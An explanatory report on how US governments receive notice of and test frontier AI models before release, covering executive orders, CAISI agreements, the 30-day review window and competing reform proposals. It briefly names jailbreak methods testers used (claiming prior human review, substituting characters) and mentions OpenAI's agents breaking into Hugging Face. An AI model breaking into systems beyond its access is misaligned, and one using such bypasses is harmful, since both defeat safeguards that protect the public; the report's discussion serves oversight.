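# Notice to governments before frontier AI releases: how much time it gives and who can delay a launch

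## What governments are told before a release, and how the practice began

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build them. The American ones include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2023, most of these companies have told at least one government about upcoming models and let government scientists try them before release, almost entirely by choice.

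Governments want to see models before release because the abilities that make a model useful to a programmer or a biologist also make it useful to an attacker. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the American testing centre's work, names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to concentrate on. A launch is also hard to undo. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but by then attackers have had access to it. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can copy and run), it cannot take them back. It is therefore far more useful to find a danger a week before launch than a week after, provided somebody has the time and authority to act.

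### Telling, testing, judging and stopping

In May 2026 the trade news site SecureWorld published *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, an article about agreements that the companies had entered voluntarily. The agreements do not require any company to pass an inspection before it may sell, although "subject to" in the headline suggests that they do. The mistake is easy to make because the word "review" covers four different things.

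Notice means telling a government that a model is planned or finished. It can include only a name and a launch date, and the officials who receive it may never get access to the model.

Early access means letting a government body use and test the model before its release. It requires more from both sides than notice alone, because the developer has to supply a working system and often technical help, and the government needs people who can test it.

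A government's opinion is what its testers conclude about a model, for instance that it can find and exploit software flaws better than earlier models could. The opinion is not binding by itself, and the testers may publish it, share it privately with the developer or keep it inside the government.

A power to delay is authority, granted by law, to stop or postpone a release the developer wants to make. The office that holds this power can be different from the one that runs the tests.

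Notice, early access, a government opinion and the power to delay can each exist without the others. The Biden administration's 2023 order required notice but no early access. The American centre tested GLM-5.2 and formed an opinion of it after the Chinese company Z.ai had released the model's weights in June 2026, and it had no means of stopping the release. The agreements that American companies have signed since 2024 provide for early access and for opinions based on it, but give no power to delay. A government with a suitable statute could block a model even if none of its scientists had ever used it.

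### From a finished model to a government action

Suppose an American developer has finished training a model and wants to launch it next month. The government can affect that launch only if every step in a series is completed, and different people are responsible for different steps.

In the United States, the developer first gives notice, usually to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. The centre has had three names, and it was called CAISI during most of the relevant events.

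Developers also give testers access to the model, often in a different version from the one the public will get. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a statement of 5 May 2026, developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If the model refuses every such request, testers learn how well the safeguards work but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

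CAISI then leads the unclassified testing. Specialists from other agencies may join, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow for classified testing. A second track, for cyber abilities, has existed since Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. There, the National Security Agency, the government's signals-intelligence and code-breaking service, leads on a classified benchmark.

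Somebody must interpret the results, and this is harder than it sounds. If a model solves seven hacking exercises out of ten, an official still does not know whether a criminal gang equipped with it could break into a hospital network that the gang could not have entered anyway. Researchers use the word "uplift" for that difference between what people can do with a model and without it. The methods for measuring it remain unsettled: only on 24 November 2026 did the centre ask for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's substitute for "AI".)

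The least clear step is who decides what to do with the test results. CAISI belongs to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department, but NIST's statement of May 2026 names no official who must act on them. The White House has meanwhile become more involved with the centre. A June letter from Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter* (2026), cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of 9 June about the White House reining in the testing unit. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a White House official's explanation that coordination with the Commerce Department had been a problem and that the centre's leaders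 needed to be nearer to where the White House makes its decisions on AI. The same month Trump gave Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the job of coordinating all federal AI policy.

The move could shorten the time between a test result and a decision. But critics warned in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, that officials with a political interest in the findings could alter or mute them. Others told the news agency that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

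As the last step, CAISI can tell the developer what it found and hope for changes. If the developer refuses, CAISI's agreements give it no further recourse, and only another part of the government, acting under some other law, could compel the developer.

Testing the model, interpreting the results, deciding what to do and acting on that decision all have to fit into the review window, the time between the start of early access and the planned release. If testing ends the evening before the launch, the developer has fully kept its promise of access, but nobody has had even a day to interpret the results, let alone act on them.

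### Promises, an order and its repeal

The practice began in July 2023, when seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the Biden White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders, and would share information about risks with governments. At the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. Neither the promises nor the agreement was legally binding. Around the same time, the British and American governments each set up an AI safety institute, to which companies could send models for testing.

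On 30 October 2023, between the July promises and the summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which had legal force. Under section 4.2, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models. The order set an initial threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a hundred million billion billion) used in training. A company above the threshold had to describe its training activities and the measures protecting them from theft, say who held the model's weights and how it guarded them, and hand over the results of its own adversarial safety tests.

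The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president authority over industry for national defence. Biden used only its power to demand information. Companies had to report, but they did not have to supply the model for testing or wait for a reply before launching. This was still the strongest notice rule the federal government had yet written for AI. Unlike the later agreements, it applied to every company above the threshold, willing or not.

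In their 2024 platform, the Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation" (quoted in The National, 2026). Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, through an order that also rescinded many of Biden's other orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the dates.

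In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reports. The institute would get access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to wording quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The service notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests or their results, and did not cover any other frontier developer. The repeal of the executive order in January 2025 ended the compulsory part of the American system, but the agreements continued because they rested on the companies' consent.

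### One office under three names

The US office that is party to those agreements began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. According to Carvao (2025), Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but in the same statement promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems secure by national security standards. Carvao found the language somewhat contradictory. FedScoop judged that the centre's main role was more or less the same, and the announcement's task list, reproduced by SSTI, still included voluntary agreements with developers.

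The second change, the centre's renaming, most likely happened between 29 September and 12 October 2026, though NIST's page for the centre gives no date. On 29 September Trump signed an order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), whose purpose, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), was to replace the term "artificial intelligence". NIST last modified its general page on AI the next day, and that page is now titled with the new term, *Super intelligence* (2017). By 12 October Reuters was calling the centre CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The tasks on the centre's page match the opening items of the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

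A secretary or a president can easily rename and redirect the centre partly because, as SecureWorld notes, it has no permanent legal standing. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the directorship after four days, reportedly because White House officials objected to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over the military use of its models. Chris Fall took over and resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to a comparison by the Associated Press.

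In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The draft on uplift, which appeared later that month, is a small exception, but it covers how to test models and does not include the government's view of any particular one.

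### Spring 2026: Mythos and the agreements of 5 May

Two events in the spring of 2026 drew political attention to the little-noticed practice of notifying governments before a release. In April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave selected organisations access through a programme named Project Glasswing so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The decision to withhold the model from the public was Anthropic's own, but it raised the question for officials of what would have happened if another company had chosen to launch a similar model.

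On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force in updated form, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). That brought the number of participating companies to five. SecureWorld described them as every major frontier developer in the country, though Meta was not among them.

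Under the new agreements, CAISI may evaluate models before and after their public release and carry out research with the companies. The two sides share information, and NIST expects the results to lead to "voluntary product improvements". Earlier work with Anthropic provides some evidence that they can. The centre's testers got past a model's safeguards by methods such as claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or substituting characters in the text, and Anthropic then fixed the vulnerabilities.

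NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This shows that companies do submit models for testing before release, but it is weaker evidence that the testing affects their launches. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before a launch, how long they lasted, or whether any company postponed or changed a release because of one.

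The announcement contains no minimum review window and does not require companies to wait for the results. It gives CAISI no right to object to a launch and mentions no penalty for a company that goes ahead against its advice. The day before the announcement, *The New York Times* reported that Mythos had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed four weeks later, left participation voluntary.

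## The case for voluntary notice without a power to block

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government early access to their models and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Its defenders think the government will learn more, and sooner, if companies cooperate voluntarily than if they are ordered to.

### Why the administration relies on consent

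Companies control everything testers need, including the model, a version without safeguards and the engineers who can explain the model's behavior. A willing company can supply all of this without a statute or a court case. OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI test their models since 2024, and three more companies joined in May 2026. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, concluded from this record that the administration could reach its goals without coercive authority.

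Legislation has moved more slowly than the order, which gave agencies 60 days to design a review framework. A White House official told Axios that they met the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Three serious bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but on 4 December one was still a discussion draft and another had only just appeared (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

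To make the scheme compulsory, the president would have needed a new statute or an existing one, which the order does not invoke. Just Security, a national-security law site, expected courts to stop any attempt without either. This supports the choice of a voluntary scheme, but it also makes the disclaimer less of a concession, because the order could not have created the power that Trump gave up.

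Secrecy is easier to defend for some parts of the process than for others. Developers are handing over unreleased products, and the order provides for confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property. The findings are also sensitive, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a particular kind of system would help others repeat the attack. Even De Mooy (2026), a policy consultant who criticizes the administration's secrecy, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that some technical detail of the tests should be classified.

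Concern about competition with China influenced Trump most. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar and still an adviser, reportedly told him in May that the companies were already cooperating and that federal review could slow them down and give China an edge. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, makes a similar forecast about restrictions on releases and adds that Chinese companies could win foreign customers.

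In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) support voluntary review but concede that a lab that takes part will ship later than one that does not. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers released six models in a recent three-month period. At that pace, 90-day reviews would keep about six models in the queue at any time and 30-day reviews about two, a large difference for a testing centre with a budget of $10 million.

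Supporters also worry that officials might misuse a veto. The James Madison Institute warned that a government with coercive authority could hold up models over political demands, such as what a chatbot may say about federal policy. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also rejected oversight of models as overreach that would chill free speech and innovation.

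Frazier and Rozenshtein also answer people who would prefer no procedure at all. Without one, they expect officials to get access through back channels, on terms that change from case to case. After a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, a White House under pressure would improvise and probably overreach. In their view, a modest voluntary procedure makes a harsh compulsory one less likely.

The testing agreements do not show that a company would hold back a profitable launch if testers asked it to. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, but only two weeks earlier an export-control order had taken Anthropic's models away from the public. It is unclear what OpenAI would have done without that example.

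### Section 3, clause by clause

The review scheme takes up less than two pages of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register. Section 3 assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI.

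Under clause (a), the agencies develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to learn the threshold in advance.

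The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone produce a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below it. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, which also cover biological and chemical risks.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model before its release, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. Elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer that doesn't take part in the framework does not violate the order.

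The access clause contains the order's only review window, and press accounts often change its meaning by shortening it. The government gets access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the date developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". This sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that gives the government a model on Monday and gives it to a bank on Wednesday still meets the clause's terms.

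The 30 days also end before the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* instead describes access 30 days before public release, and King & Spalding's summary is similar. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 September, trusted partners on 1 October and the public on 1 November. The government has the model for 61 days before the public launch, but the review window is only 30 days. If the government gets access on 28 September and the other dates stay the same, the window is three days. The order sets no interval between the release to partners and the public launch, and it does not cover a developer that skips the partner stage.

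Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Sacks relied on this clause when he answered fears of an "FDA for AI", a comparison with the agency that must approve medicines before they can be sold. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), published on the conservative media site NewsBusters, quotes him as saying that the order "expressly forbids" new licensing.

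This is accurate about section 3 but leaves out section 5, which preserves federal agencies' authority under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore kept its export-control powers and used them against Anthropic ten days later. Under section 5, the order also gives no one an enforceable right. If officials asked for a 40th day, a developer could refuse, but it could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

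### How 90 days became 30

The order nearly took effect twelve days earlier with a longer window. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

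Reports differed on whether that draft would have compelled companies to take part. One likely source of the confusion is Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who described a process in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) in which developers would release models only after these had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". On the day of the cancelled signing, ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* said that developers "could be forced" to hand over models. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reported that the plan was compulsory at first and that officials later made participation voluntary. Semafor, by contrast, reported that the draft would not have created an official licensing regime.

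The draft order that Trump refused to sign on 21 May was voluntary, although officials may have discussed a compulsory version earlier. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces its full text. The draft provides for a "voluntary framework" with access for "up to 90 days", and its disclaimer of licensing is word for word the same as the one in the order that Trump did sign.

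Little else changed between the two texts. In section 3, the drafters replaced 90 with 30, involved the Commerce Secretary by name and adjusted some wording. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described the earlier version as having "stricter requirements", and the longer window is the only difference in section 3 that fits. The same article credits Sacks with securing both the shorter window and a voluntary framework, after others had pushed for a mandatory one. The leaked draft was already voluntary, so if he did win the argument over compulsion, he won it before the leak.

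The objections to 90 days were mainly commercial. Sacks and some AI companies called the period too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, critics also feared that it could stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing. Reported opponents included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, while OpenAI reportedly supported the draft. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation".

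Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wanted more than the draft offered, and had asked Trump a few days earlier to make testing of advanced models mandatory. According to WIRED, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order over the following week. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models were getting more powerful and that the government could not put off a framework forever.

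Trump gave his approval on the evening of 1 June because he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. In these accounts, the 30-day period came out of a negotiation over what companies would tolerate. No official quoted in them justified either that period or the original 90 days with an estimate of how long it takes to test a model.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the final version with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other invited companies, but did not let them scan or photograph it. Companies that are supposed to follow the framework have therefore been working largely from memory.

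Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), published the same day. They described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of either the capabilities or the risks. Reviewers would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and employees' access would be limited during the 30 days. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

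Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they meant to release. Test results from a near-final model are more likely to apply to the released product. But a near-final model comes late, when the company has probably planned its launch and has less time to fix any problems testers find.

The "closed-source" condition excludes models whose weights the developer publishes. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported this exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption does not come from the order, which bases coverage on cyber capability alone, and it leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo. It does nothing to make a dangerous open model safer, though a defender could argue on competitive grounds that an American review would never reach Chinese open models and would only delay the American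 ones that compete with them. The framework reportedly goes further, stating that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told reporters who asked about this that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials have a good reason to hide which hacking tasks a model must complete to count as dangerous. It is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing when the 30 days begin or which office a company should call.

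Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation criticized the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026) and objected to governing the technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, argued in a post quoted in another Fortune (2026) article that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only the companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, said in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) that he saw a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" developing.

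Secrecy also discourages participation, which a voluntary scheme depends on. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not opt in, because they did not know enough about what they would be joining. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. At the time, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for publication.

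A second Axios article, *Scoop* (2026), reported on 9 September that the final text had no procedure for reporting incidents publicly, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Companies still did not know how to begin a review, who would examine their models or what "covered" meant. One source summarised the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The White House replied that it was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

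The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). One question still open in October was whether companies that follow the framework may also show their models to foreign governments.

### Criticisms and replies

The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the voluntary structure could leave gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. On developers declining, supporters can fairly respond that five of the largest American companies already have testing agreements with CAISI. The worry about a narrow definition looks better founded than it did when the service published its briefing in July, because open models were excluded a month later.

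The service also noted that the order provides no new money and leaves it unclear which organisations should do the technical work. According to accounts from September, the framework had not clarified this. The service added that gathering details of unreleased models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target. The reported access logs and secure storage at least partly address that risk.

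De Mooy concedes that governments can reasonably review frontier models before release, as they have long done with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions: what makes a model covered, how long a review can last and what happens when time runs out, who chooses the organisations that get early access, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn.

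De Mooy's question about time matters most for the review window. The order does not specify when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens if they end without a result. Such rules may be needed even in a voluntary scheme, where the developer is free to launch. She cites GPT-5.6, where OpenAI waited at the government's request, as a sign that launching is less simple in practice. She proposes that the framework set a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model by default unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

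In response to the argument for secrecy about coverage, De Mooy proposes publishing a simple trigger for review and keeping the dangerous-capability tests behind it secret. She cites American export controls, which have for decades used published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Companies could work out their obligations without knowing how officials ran their tests. She admits that the obvious equivalent for AI, the amount of computation used in training, is a crude screen, since developers can improve a model's abilities after training with little extra computation and stay below the threshold.

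When De Mooy wrote in August, roughly 100 organisations had early access, with no published criteria for choosing them, and developers had no way to appeal. She also repeats a report that the administration told CAISI, days after Trump signed the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The order contains no such instruction, but the report is consistent with questions that members of Congress were asking that month about the missing publications. De Mooy wants annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. These figures would not reveal how to attack a computer, so the argument that findings are too sensitive to publish does not apply to them.

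Mingyan (Iris) Liu raises a different problem in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Liu objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Power is a little less concentrated under the order than this suggests, since several agencies develop the benchmark together and the Director must consult others, but none of them can overrule the Director.

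Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu acknowledges that an additional assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable. Under a 30-day maximum, though, any time an outside assessor takes leaves less for the government's own testers and decision-makers, unless they work in parallel.

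The most damaging criticism is that the scheme has stopped being voluntary. Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the June action against Anthropic now acts as a threat to every developer that considers refusing a request. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the industry, reached the same view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

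The administration can still cite clause (c), and no company has been penalised for staying out of the framework itself. But if developers cooperate because they fear an export-control order, their cooperation is no longer evidence that a voluntary framework works. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that a compulsory regime would first need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which the classified benchmark provides. A later Congress or president could keep the benchmark and remove the disclaimer.

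### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it was to consult groups including AI companies, infrastructure operators, and consumer and religious organisations. Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) reports that the force's task is to carry out an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six frontier developers, and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

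By mid-October the Super Intelligence Force was working to a 120-day timetable and had told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The reporting requirement partly addresses the gap in incident reporting that Axios had found a month earlier. The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

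None of these reported steps changes the review before release. The 30-day maximum still has no matching minimum, the Director of the NSA still designates covered models, and the force still has no power to delay a launch. The auditors could add a check independent of the government's testers, but nothing reported so far requires a developer to wait for the auditors' findings.

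## The case for required testing or audits without a government veto

Many people who think the voluntary scheme is too weak still do not want officials to decide which models may launch. They want Congress to require developers to submit models for testing or hire outside auditors, and to publish the results. Developers would still decide whether to release their models.

Supporters of required testing or audits argue that a developer can leave its agreement with CAISI or never sign one, and that a company with alarming test results has the most reason to do so. A requirement also gives the government a reason to build up its staff. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an Institute for Law and AI essay, Bullock (2026) argues that if AI does come to threaten national security, only the federal government will have the means to regulate it, and that the government cannot acquire the expertise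 in days or even months. Bullock therefore wants a statute early, even if the Commerce Department applies it badly at first.

On this view, a veto invites delay and political use. An official who clears a model that later causes harm takes the blame, while hardly anyone notices when a useful model arrives six months late, so waiting is safer for the official. The James Madison Institute's warning about political demands also applies to a veto created by statute. Bullock complains that in the June export-control order against Anthropic, officials used powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Bullock considers this a serious problem even if the order was justified.

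The leading AI companies disagree about whether a government agency should be able to block releases. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and that all three proposed bodies able to limit access to dangerous ones. Amodei does want an agency that can block releases, but OpenAI's own plan, published six weeks earlier, would not give the government's testers that power.

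### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The company asks Congress to begin by making CAISI permanent, with clear legal authority, enough money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. The most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, but only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI does not say who would decide when CAISI has reached that point, so the requirement might not begin for years if Congress underfunded the centre.

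CAISI's testers would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product as released. They would recommend changes but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to launch, and would have to publish the findings and its response. A new version of a tested model would need another evaluation only if it crossed a set threshold, so companies would not have to wait for testing before every small update.

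OpenAI's plan covers more than the executive order does. It calls for evaluations of hacking, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, loss of human control, and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated copy of the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, sees a danger that California's working law could disappear before there is a working federal one. Congress can override state law in a single vote, but CAISI needs years to develop its tests.

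### What happens when the deadline passes

OpenAI wants a legal time limit for each evaluation but does not say how long it should be. Under its proposal, a developer could launch without penalty if CAISI missed the limit because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints".

Suppose the law allowed 30 days and CAISI had a single team that needed 20 days for each model. The team could keep up with one submission a month. But if three companies each submitted a model on the same day, the team would finish the first on day 20 and be halfway through the second on day 30, when all three could launch. The third would reach the public without any government test, even though its developer had complied with the law.

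Khan considers this rule the design's weak point, because it binds developers least when the testers are most overloaded. A government could also cut CAISI's budget and so make the duty ineffective without repealing it. A developer could exploit the rule too, because the phrase "other constraints" is broad enough to cover delays the company itself caused, for instance by supplying a version of the model that kept breaking down. A statute could prevent this by starting the clock only once testers had working access.

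Dropping the deadline would not solve the problem, because an agency could then veto a release in practice by never finishing its evaluation. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example above, 15 extra days would let the team finish the second model on day 40 but leave only five days for the third. Such an extension would also give the government a small power to delay, so anyone who adopts it gives up the principle that the government may never hold back a launch.

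Money alone may not remove the bottleneck. Khan points out that testing a finished model takes fairly little computing power compared with training one. The shortage is of people who know how to test frontier models, and AI companies pay them more than the government can. Khan also questions why OpenAI wants CAISI to certify a network of private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers to examine, so government staff could do the work themselves, perhaps sooner, and would not depend on fees from the companies they assessed.

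### Hassabis's standards body

In July Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed giving the testing to a new organisation. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers at the industry's expense, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of the new organisation's money. It would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model scoring above its thresholds would count as frontier. Hassabis would let the rules cover foreign and open models, whereas the White House framework reportedly leaves out models whose weights are public.

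At first, developers would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release", in Hassabis's words. Like the executive order, this wording sets a maximum and no minimum. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune article, incorrectly gives the period as at least 30 days.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would be "required to pass" them before deployment in the American market. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis's opposition to a pre-release requirement therefore covers only the first phase, after which an industry-funded body under federal oversight would decide whether models could launch. The essay does not specify who would judge the tests good enough, or by what date. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety research group LawZero,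 accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system.

The proposal drew unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Altman and Musk called it thoughtful, and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations. Hassabis told Axios that the body should have a mostly independent board and be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

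FINRA's record is a reason for caution. Kahn cites a study of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", by SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises lawyers in securities disputes. FINRA labeled no brokerages in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved it. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay the fines than to comply. An AI body would have far fewer members, each paying a larger share of its budget, so it might find them even harder to discipline.

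### Release duties in California and New York

State law already imposes some duties at release. California's SB 53, whose main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a model card describing its abilities and limits and the results of the safety tests done under that framework. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of New York's amended RAISE Act as substantially identical. A developer can publish the model card on launch day, and neither law requires it to give a state official access to the model or to wait for anyone's opinion.

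The main difference Bullock identifies between New York's law and SB 53 is that New York's Department of Financial Services has some authority to write regulations, which could in theory make developers disclose more. Bullock doubts, however, that a state financial regulator could closely supervise software companies in California. A company can comply with SB 53 while disclosing very little. Bullock's example is xAI, whose published framework describes its practices only in cursory and general terms.

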